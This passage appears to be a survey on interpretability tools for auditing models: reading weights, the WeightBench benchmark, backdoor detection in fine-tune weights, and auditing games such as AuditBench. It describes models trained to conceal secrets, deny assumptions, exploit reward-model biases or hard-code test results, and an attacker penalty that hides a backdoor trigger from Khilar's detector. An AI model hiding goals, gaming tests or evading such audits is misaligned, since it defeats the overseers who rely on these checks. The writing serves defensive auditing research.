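| Control | What stays the same | What changes | Answer |
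|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffled weights | Layer sizes and the values in each array | The learned arrangement | CIFAR-10, 45% confidence |
| Reordered outputs | The learned arrangement | Which output number belongs to which class | CIFAR-10, 72% confidence, with the right groups but wrong names |
| Satellite images (SAT-6) | The size of the input images | How well known the dataset is | Photographs of animals, 70% confidence |

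The shuffled control can't show which parts of an answer depend on the learned arrangement, because it destroys everything a reader could use. Reordering the outputs showed that the grouping came from the weights and the names came from memory. In another session, Opus had described this limit itself: "The weights show which outputs pair up, but not which member is which."

The satellite network was 99.57% accurate, so poor training can't explain the third result. Opus correctly found that a feature for dark green favoured output 4, but it labelled that output "frog" when the correct label was trees. It also misidentified the training data of two networks trained on KMNIST, a collection of Japanese characters, as MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, with 80% and 85% confidence.

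But some of the reasoning behind the wrong names was good. The prompt described the KMNIST images as colour, but Opus worked out that they were grey. In a grey image the three colour channels are identical, so training changes their weights equally, and any difference between them must come from the random starting values. Those values usually lie within $\pm 1/\sqrt{27} \approx \pm 0.192$ for this layer, which allows a difference of at most 0.385. The largest difference in the two networks was 0.367. The test is not conclusive, because two networks trained on colour photographs of fast food also stayed just below the limit. Opus also recognised that one network had stopped after about three training steps. Each step keeps 90% of a stored variance that starts at 1, and many of the stored values were near $0.9^3 = 0.729$.

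Ahmed concludes that Opus combines accurate local arithmetic with memories of well-known datasets, and finds no evidence that it traces a computation through the middle layers. This fits what Goworek and colleagues saw in the game networks, where the descriptions got the layout right and often named a familiar game. Recognition alone can't explain the results, because CIFAR-10 and KMNIST networks of the same shape got different descriptions with the same prompt, so the weights must have affected the output. These experiments also don't rule out that a language model could trace a trained network. Ahmed ran most conditions only once, and following about 125,000 weights without a calculator may be infeasible for any reader. The results on copying heads suggest that using code can partly overcome this difficulty.

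### WeightBench

In *WeightBench*, Marasini, Khadka and Rahimi (2026) let agents use code but try to prevent them from learning about a network by running it. Ten of the benchmark's 42 tasks are on reading weights. An agent may have to name the game a network plays, find the copying heads in a transformer whose input and output layers are missing, or say what a model learned from further training.

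For the reading tasks, the agent is not allowed to run the network. The benchmark enforces this with a modified version of NumPy, the Python array library, that tracks what the agent does with the weights. If the agent multiplies an input by one weight matrix, applies a nonlinear function and multiplies the result by another weight matrix, the software records a forbidden run. A limit on computation wouldn't work, because legitimate ways of analysing a matrix often take more computation than running the network once. In tests of 29 ways of cheating, the software flagged 28 and blocked the other. It raised no false alarms in 90 honest runs.

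Every task has a score between 0 and 1:

$$S = S^{+}\cdot e^{-\alpha D}\cdot(1-0.1\,u)\cdot\left(1-0.1\,\frac{E}{E_{\text{budget}}}\right)$$

$S^{+}$ measures success at the task, $D$ the damage to the network's other abilities, $u$ the size of the edit, and $E$ the use of permitted test runs. With $\alpha \approx 2.23$, a 10% loss of other abilities lowers the score by 20%. For example, an edit with $S^{+} = 0.6$ and $D = 0.1$ that uses half of each budget scores $0.6 \times 0.8 \times 0.95 \times 0.95 \approx 0.43$. Because the factors multiply, an edit that achieves nothing scores zero, even if it is small and uses few test runs.

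A reading task involves no edit, so $D$ and $u$ are zero and the score is essentially the accuracy of the answer. GPT-6.1-sol averaged 0.928 on reading, Claude Opus 5.5 0.744 and DeepSeek v4-flash 0.470. The true gap between the first two may be smaller, because the software scores suspicious runs as zero until a person reviews them, and nobody had yet reviewed the 7 such runs of GPT-6.1-sol or the 11 of Opus. GPT-6.1-sol also had only one run per task, so a single run scored as zero could lower its reading average by as much as 0.1.

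Marasini and colleagues try to rule out memorised answers by training new networks and then reordering or rotating their hidden dimensions without changing their behaviour. An agent therefore can't remember that a certain head in a certain layer does the copying. But the inputs and outputs have to stay in place, so an agent could still recognise Breakout from the bottom row of the grid and score as well as one that had worked out the whole strategy.

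In another part of the benchmark, which tests something closer to understanding, the agent has to decide whether a model lacks a skill or has it but can't use it because of an obstacle. The Claude models scored about 0.49 to 0.50, the same as random guessing, and GPT-6.1-sol scored 0.26.

### Backdoors in a fine-tuning change

An auditor who has the original version of a fine-tuned model can subtract its weights and examine only the change. In *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?*, Bulut (2026) gave a language model the weights and let it write its own analysis code. It identified the backdoored model in all 17 pairs of one clean and one backdoored model, but caught only 2 of the 17 backdoors when judging models one at a time. Success on pairs, as in the first test by Goworek and colleagues, may therefore be weak evidence of performance in real audits, where a clean version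 is seldom available for comparison.

For the main study, Bulut wrote a fixed script that turns the change into a one-page summary, and GPT-6 Astra read only the page. The targets were fine-tuned copies of Gemma 3 270M that write code for web requests. When a secret phrase appears in the prompt, a backdoored copy sends the request to an address ending in ".invalid" instead of ".test". Part of the page comes from the last MLP. For a token with embedding $e_t$, the script computes

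$$E\,\big(g \odot [\mathrm{MLP}_{\text{new}}(e_t) - \mathrm{MLP}_{\text{old}}(e_t)]\big),$$

where $E$ turns a vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary and $g$ is the scaling that comes just before. The page lists the five tokens whose scores rise most. For the token "test", a typical backdoored copy raised "invalid" and four variants of it, which none of 22 clean copies did.

Astra flagged 40 of 47 backdoored models, describing the change correctly each time, and 7 of 320 clean ones. If 1 model in 100 had this backdoor, about 28% of the models Astra flagged would have it. The equivalent figure for the weight oracle of Kabra and colleagues is 4.5%, on a different and much smaller type of model. Astra's verdicts depended on the rows that showed the change. When Bulut removed those rows, it flagged none of the 47, and when he removed the same number of other rows, it flagged 41.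 Astra also took account of what the fine-tuning was supposed to do, and flagged only one of the 47 when its instructions allowed the new address.

However, the script extracts most of the information from the weights. A simple rule applied to the same page also caught 40 of the 47, with 26 false alarms, and Astra's overall advantage was not statistically significant. Astra caught 46 when it was shown the differences in output from running each model on six ordinary tasks without the secret phrase. On adapters, Astra caught none of 48 backdoors from the weights, but 41 from the outputs. The page also can't show the trigger, because it describes only what the fine-tuned model writes.

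Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, looks for the trigger instead, with a formula and no language model. If fine-tuning taught a model to watch for a token, the early matrices that read this token should have changed in a way that affects it unusually strongly. Let $\Delta W$ be the difference between such a matrix in the suspect and in a trusted reference model, and $x_k$ the usual input to that layer for token $k$, which Khilar measures by running the original model. For each layer, Khilar averages $\lVert \Delta W x_k\rVert$ over the matrices to get a value $\sigma_k$, then computes

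$$z_k = \frac{\sigma_k - \mu_k}{s_k},$$

where $\mu_k$ and $s_k$ are the mean and standard deviation of the same quantity among clean fine-tuned models. This comparison is essential, because even two unrelated clean models largely agree on which tokens have high values of $\sigma_k$ (the correlation is 0.78). The method reports the word-like token with the highest $z_k$ in any of the early layers it scans. For the trigger "Quartz ledger:", it returned "ledger" from a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens.

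Khilar fixed the method before testing it on new triggers, and it named a token from the trigger for all 14 ordinary backdoors. Goel and colleagues' adapters had found none of their 100 triggers, but those were three-digit codes, which Khilar's method would also miss because it ignores numbers. The method finds a trace of the trigger rather than the mechanism behind it, since restoring every scanned matrix to its original values left the backdoor working 97% of the time.

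An attacker who knows the formula can defeat the method and keep the backdoor working. Khilar added the trigger's value of $\lVert \Delta W x_k\rVert^2$ as a penalty during the poisoning, at four strengths for each of two triggers. The backdoors still worked every time, and the method found neither trigger at any strength. In all eight models the trigger still ranked first in some part of the scanned layers, but other tokens scored higher elsewhere, and Khilar has no rule for deciding where an auditor should look.

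## Comparing different tools on the same task

Khilar's formula returns a token, a labelled SAE feature comes with a phrase, and an activation oracle answers whatever question it receives. The usual scores can't compare these tools because each score requires a different kind of output: fuzzing requires a label, the fraction of variance explained requires a reconstruction, and a backdoor detector's AUROC requires one number per network. Researchers can still compare the tools by giving a person or an AI agent a task about the target model, with and without each tool, and measuring the difference in success, which they call uplift.

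A task for comparing tools needs a correct answer that doesn't depend on any of them. The task could be to predict how the target network behaves on new or altered inputs, which the experimenter can check by running the network. But someone who knows how language models usually behave can often guess right without any information from inside the network. The task could also be to find a behaviour that the experimenter planted, though planted behaviours may be unlike the ones that arise by accident. A third option is to change the target's behaviour in an intended way.

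### Editing the target

*Through the Looking Glass* (2026) tests the names it gives to a transformer's components by amplifying the components. If a name is right, multiplying the component's activation by 2, 4 or 8 should affect the tokens the name predicts more than the tokens that other components promote. It did in 97% of 360 edits. This is limited evidence for the names, because they are based partly on which tokens each component's weights write to the output, and amplifying a component should promote those tokens almost automatically.

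Edits can also work for the wrong reason. In Gemma's arithmetic, vectors from other problems corrected about as many answers as the right vectors did. Conversely, a good explanation may not help with editing. *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* (2026) cites a 2025 finding that a unit's interpretability is only a weak guide to its usefulness for steering. Some tools don't produce an edit at all. Somebody would have to turn an oracle's answer into a vector by another method, and the score would then depend on that method as well.

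### Trojans in image classifiers

Most direct comparisons of tools have used planted behaviours. In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) planted 12 trojans (backdoors) in a ResNet-50 that classified ImageNet photographs. Four were triggered by a small patch (such as a smiley emoji), four by a visual style (such as wood grain) and four by an ordinary object. For example, the network might label a photograph a cicada because it contained a fork.

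The first test covered 16 saliency tools, which highlight the parts of an image that influenced the output. These tools had a large advantage because they received images that already contained the trigger. Yet most were little or no better at locating it than a simple edge detector, which doesn't use the network at all.

Nine other methods searched for features that push the network towards a given class, without needing images of the trigger. Each method produced ten pictures per trojan, and 100 people used them to pick the trigger from eight options. With the best method's pictures, people picked correctly 49% of the time, compared with 12.5% for random guessing.

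*The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) describes the competition that followed. One entry beat the record on the 12 known trojans. The organisers also included four more trojans whose triggers they kept secret. Two of the five entries named all four triggers, two named three, and one named only one, a spoon. Both entries that named all four compared the trojaned network with a clean one, which auditors don't always have. One way they did this was to list the concepts that affected the trojaned network more. The methods also started from the class that the trigger produces, which an auditor would have to discover first. Style triggers remained difficult for every method.

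### Models that keep a secret

Karvonen and colleagues compared activation oracles with other tools on three kinds of language model that conceal something. The first kind, the Taboo models, hint at a secret word. The second kind have learned to assume that the user is a man, or a woman, and to deny making that assumption. The third kind, used in the side-constraint task, receive an extra instruction in base64, an encoding that makes text unreadable to people, and follow it without revealing it.

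The competing results came from an earlier study by other researchers, who tried five tools that use the model's internals and five that don't. They tuned a separate procedure of up to four steps for each task. For the oracle, Karvonen and colleagues wrote two questions per task and kept the one that did better on a separate set of prompts.

The oracle found the secret 21% of the time on Taboo, compared with 4% for the best other tool that uses the model's internals. On the side constraint, the oracle scored 59% and the best other internal tool scored 52%. The oracle also beat the other internal tools on the user's gender. Its lead was smaller over methods that use only the model's text. The best of these methods made the model continue a user's message that began with words like "The secret is", and it beat the oracle on one of the three tasks.

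In the fourth task, an auditing agent had to work out what further training had changed in the six models that had learned to give harmful advice on finance, medicine or extreme sports. The oracle did about as well as the Activation Difference Lens, which needs its steering strength adjusted over about 100 runs. Overall, the oracle matched or beat the best competitor on three of the four tasks. Its convenience may matter more than its accuracy, since it needed one question where the other tools needed a procedure built for the task. The 21% also depends on the researchers' decision to give the oracle the activations from the whole prompt, which they did for simplicity, although a single activation worked better on Taboo.

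### The hidden-objective audit

In an auditing game, one team plants a behaviour in a model and another tries to find it. The best-known target is a Claude Haiku 3.5 model organism with a concealed motive. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) recount in *AuditBench* that three of four human teams uncovered the motive in the original game. People can't play again once they know the answer, so later versions use AI agents as auditors.

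Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used this target to test natural language autoencoders (NLAs). The target was first trained on invented documents about a study of reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. The study listed 52 biases that reward models supposedly share, such as favoring chocolate in recipes. Further training then taught the target to exploit 47 of them and hide that it was doing so. The auditor, Claude Sonnet 4.6, could always talk to the target, and in different runs it also had an NLA, an SAE, a search tool for the training data, or a combination. To succeed, it had to establish that the target had learned of these biases as a documented phenomenon, not just list the target's odd habits.

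Anthropic reports that, without access to the training data, agents with an NLA won 12% to 15% of the time and agents without one won less than 3%, even with other interpretability tools. In a typical win, the agent got the target to show a habit, ran the NLA on the reply, and found descriptions that mentioned known reward-model biases. The NLA also helped agents that could search all the training data. The SAE didn't reliably help in any setting. It had features for single habits, such as adding chocolate, but none for the idea that connected them.

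With the search tool, agents that could search only the pretraining data did better than agents that could search all the training data. Agents with access to all of it mostly searched the later stages of training, where they expected a fault to be. Those limited to the pretraining data soon searched for "reward model" and found the invented documents. An NLA did not help in this setting and was almost a distraction. A comparison of tools therefore also measures how an agent chooses where to search.

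Two choices may have favoured the NLA. The researchers trained it at a layer just before the middle of the network, where earlier work on the same target had located a feature for reward-model bias. NLAs trained at a later layer mentioned particular biases but not reward models, so an auditor who chose that layer would probably have missed the motive. The researchers also changed the grading instructions, because the old ones gave too little credit to evidence from inside the model, and checked the new grader against 22 reports that two of them had graded by hand. The change is reasonable, but it can help only agents whose tools provide such evidence. The NLA made no significant difference on the simpler job of listing the target's habits.

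### AuditBench

A result from one planted motive may not hold for others, so Sheshadri and colleagues made 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B covering 14 behaviours, such as flattering every user, opposing AI regulation or quietly favouring Russia's interests. They planted each behaviour by training on either example conversations or documents that describe the behaviour. They then used two methods to train the models not to confess. The stronger method, KTO, uses a model's earlier confessions as examples of what to avoid.

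The auditor, Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and ended every run with ten guesses about the planted behaviour. A run succeeded if any guess was correct.

| What the auditor had besides ordinary chat | Success |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Raw text for the target to continue, with automated prompts | 58.0% |
| The target writes the user's messages, with automated prompts | 53.2% |
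| Fixed openings for the target's replies, with automated prompts | 51.6% |
| Any of these three without automated prompts | 34.5–35.0% |
| Conversations recorded by Petri, another auditing agent | 30.9% |
| Steering the target towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools use a second language model to write many varied prompts, run the target model on all of them and return the results. They don't use the target model's internals. The same techniques didn't help the auditor when it had to write the prompts itself.

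Tools that read or change activations helped on the easiest models, which had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confession. Five such tools averaged 46.9% success on these models, compared with 40.2% for chat alone. On the KTO models, they did slightly worse than chat alone. Activation oracles and one kind of steering worked best. SAEs and the logit lens, which translates a middle layer's activations into likely next tokens, helped little.

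Sheshadri and colleagues found that a tool could provide the right evidence and still not help the auditor, a problem they call the tool-to-agent gap. In two-thirds of the runs that offered raw text completion, the auditor never used it. Sometimes the evidence misled the auditor. When steered towards honesty, the target often reported faults it didn't have, and the auditor followed these up. In other cases, the auditor failed to make sense of good evidence. For a model that cheats on programming tasks by hard-coding the expected test results, an SAE showed features about the input and output formats of programming contests, but the auditor kept asking general questions about puzzles and code.

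It is hard to judge the explainers from the success rates alone, because a low rate may mean that the explanation was wrong or that a fairly small model couldn't use it. The combined result of explainer and model is the right measure for a working audit, but researchers who want to improve the explainer also have to check whether its output contained the answer.

### Predicting the effect of a prompt edit

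A fairer test of a tool might use behaviours that nobody planted. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (*Would this change your answer?*, 2026) collected them by running models on real users' prompts, 30 times each, and having Claude Opus 4.6 pick out surprising behaviours. Opus then edited each prompt in 10 to 15 ways to find the cause. For example, Gemma-3-27B had to explain a function, randomNum(max, min), that picks a random whole number from 0 to max − 1 and adds min. In 26 of 30 replies, it gave the range of randomNum(10, 2) as 2 to 9, when the correct range is 2 to 11. When Opus renamed the two parameters a and b, the mistake appeared in one of 30 replies, so the original names had caused it.

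Each edit gave a test question with a known answer. A predictor saw the original conversation and a description of the edit, then gave the probability that the edit changed the behaviour's frequency by at least 30 percentage points. To keep the answers clear, the researchers used only edits that changed the frequency by at least 50 points or at most 15. Some predictors could also call a tool up to five times. These predictors could read the target's activations but not change anything, because a predictor that could edit the prompt would run the experiment instead of predicting the result.

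The table gives the AUROC on 1,294 questions about Gemma for three models in the role of predictor.

| What the predictor had | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| With an activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| With an NLA | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| With an SAE | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

None of the tools improved Gemini's predictions over reading the conversation alone, and two made them clearly worse. The result was the same for a second target, Qwen3-8B. It also held when the researchers tried to make the tools work by varying the number of calls and positions, rewriting the instructions by hand, and having Claude Fable 5 optimise them overnight.

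The tools did change the predictions. With the NLA, Opus was more likely to predict that an edit would have no effect. Its accuracy rose from 74% to 81% on edits that had no effect and fell from 73% to 63% on edits that had one. In one case, Gemma called a tool with the channel name "xqc", which it had copied from the default setting of an unrelated tool. The NLA's descriptions mentioned famous streamers, and xqc is one, so Opus concluded that Gemma had chosen a celebrity's name and that changing the default wouldn't matter. Without the NLA, Opus had noticed that the name came from the default.

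The descriptions usually mentioned both the cause and the behaviour, but the predictor read one that linked them causally in only three of the 479 cases where the edit mattered. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that activations may contain little information about what the model would have done otherwise, though Denamganaï used a linear classifier to find some information about hints that the NLA descriptions had missed. Karvonen and colleagues say that the activations may lack the information or the descriptions may omit it, and add that some effects may be impossible to predict without running the edit.

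The researchers also trained the target model to predict its own behaviour from such questions. Qwen3-8B and a much larger Qwen model both did nearly as well as Opus 4.8 did when it read the same conversations. But when the researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the same data about Qwen3-8B, it predicted Qwen3-8B's behaviour as well as Qwen3-8B did. Li and colleagues had found that models have an advantage in explaining themselves, but that advantage didn't appear on this wider range of behaviours.

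Supporters of NLAs could reply that NLAs are mainly useful for suggesting explanations for other methods to test. To examine this, the researchers took four published cases in which an NLA had revealed a cause, including the English prompts that got replies in Russian. They described only the behaviour to Claude Opus 4.1 and 4.5, both older than the NLA paper, and asked for five possible causes. In every case, the published cause was among the first three guesses in at least six of ten attempts. NLAs may therefore be less necessary for generating ideas than the case studies imply. However, the people who wrote the descriptions knew the causes, and their wording could have made the causes easier to guess.

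### Planted and natural behaviours

The kinds of tool that helped find planted secrets did not help with natural behaviours. Karvonen and colleagues suggest this is because narrow training on a secret word leaves that word in the activations even when the prompt is unrelated to it, so an auditor can look for any concept that doesn't belong. The cause of a natural behaviour is usually something in the prompt, such as a parameter's name, so it does belong in the activations and nothing marks it as the cause.

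AuditBench supports the worry that results depend on how researchers plant a behaviour. Averaged over all the tools, auditors succeeded on 51.3% of runs with the easiest group of models and 22.2% with the hardest, although both groups had the same 14 behaviours. On the hardest group, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 points. Researchers can make planted behaviours less conspicuous by adding ordinary conversations to the training data, and these made up 90% of the data for the Taboo models. Nobody knows which training method produces behaviours most like faults that develop by themselves.

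The comparison between planted and natural behaviours is confounded, though, because the tasks differed too. The task in the auditing games is to find what is unusual about a model, while the task in the prompt-edit test is to predict whether a particular change would matter. A tool could be good at the first and useless for the second, whether the behaviour was planted or natural. Separating the effect of the task from the effect of the behaviour's origin would require using the same task for both kinds of behaviour.

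None of these comparisons on language models included an explainer that reads raw weights. WeightBench doesn't let the agent run the network, so it can't show whether reading the weights adds anything to ordinary testing. An explainer that reads weights could take the prompt-edit test under its current rules, and Karvonen and colleagues mention access to the weights as one possible way to recover the missing causal information.

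### Conditions for a fair comparison

Equal access is hard to arrange. AuditBench stopped each investigation after the auditor had written 25,000 tokens, but didn't count the tools' output. The three winning tools each used a second language model and drew many extra samples from the target, so part of their lead may come from additional computation. The prompt-edit test allowed five calls to each tool, but five calls to an NLA can return 160 long descriptions, compared with five answers from an oracle. A fair comparison would fix the total computation, including the target's, and separately report the computation used to train each tool. Access to training data and to a clean version of the model should also be equal, since either can determine the result.

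The comparison also needs a strong text-only baseline, tuned as much as the tool is. Without one, the oracle's lead on Taboo would look like the complete result. Karvonen and colleagues spent most of their effort on the tools and still found no uplift, which makes that finding more convincing, but the same imbalance would be a reason to doubt a positive result.

Researchers should also test tools on behaviours that they did not use while developing them. Sheshadri and colleagues set aside 12 models, covering six of the behaviours, for adjusting their tools, but their published results include those behaviours. One of the 12 models also appears in one of their two showcase examples, where an SAE raised the auditor's success at finding opposition to AI regulation from one run in 16 to eight in 16.

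Even with all this in place, chance can produce a sizeable gap. Suppose that an agent runs 100 audits without a tool and succeeds in 40, then runs 100 with the tool and succeeds in 55. The gain is 15 percentage points. If the audits are independent, its standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.40\times 0.60}{100}+\frac{0.55\times 0.45}{100}}\approx 0.07,$$

or about 7 points. A 95% interval runs from about 1 point to 29, so the tool probably helps, but it might help very little.

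Audits of the same model are not independent. Suppose the 100 audits were ten runs on each of ten models, with the same models in both conditions. The experimenter should then compute the gain for each model and see how much it varies between models. If the ten gains have a standard deviation of 30 points, the standard error of their average is $30/\sqrt{10}\approx 9.5$ points, and a gain of 15 points could easily be luck. More runs on the same ten models would only partly reduce this error, so the experimenter needs more models.

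The example still leaves out false alarms, as AuditBench does, where every model has a planted behaviour and nine wrong guesses cost nothing. Suppose the agent also audits 100 clean models, and that the tool raises the number it wrongly reports from 10 to 25. The tool has then added as many false reports as true ones, and perhaps only made the agent readier to report something. If one model in 100 really has a hidden behaviour, the share of reports that are right falls from

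$$\frac{0.40\times0.01}{0.40\times0.01+0.10\times0.99}\approx 3.9\%\quad\text{to}\quad\frac{0.55\times0.01}{0.55\times0.01+0.25\times0.99}\approx 2.2\%.$$

### Rewarding a method over many tasks

One proposal would turn such comparisons into a training signal for AI systems that invent interpretability methods. A new method first analyses the target without knowing what the analysis is for. A separate agent then attempts a set of tasks, once with the analysis and once without it. In a simple form, the reward over $n$ tasks is

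$$R=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\Big[(P_t^{\text{with}}-P_t^{\text{without}})+\lambda\,(C_t^{\text{without}}-C_t^{\text{with}})\Big],$$

where $P_t$ is the agent's performance on task $t$, $C_t$ the computation it uses, and $\lambda$ the value of saving computation. The tasks might include estimating how well the target could perform with the best possible prompt, or predicting which training example would improve it most. The inventor never sees the tasks that decide the reward, so a trick that works on only one kind of question earns little.

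The formula works the same way for any kind of output, such as a list of labels, an oracle or a description of the weights, and it includes a competitor without the tool. But it doesn't count the resources used for the first analysis, which favours methods that need a lot of training, such as NLAs. The tasks also need answers that a computer can check reliably, because a system trained on a language model's scores would learn to exploit that model's mistakes. This rules out directly rewarding a method for finding a goal that a model hides over a long period, and success on shorter tasks might not carry over to finding such goals.
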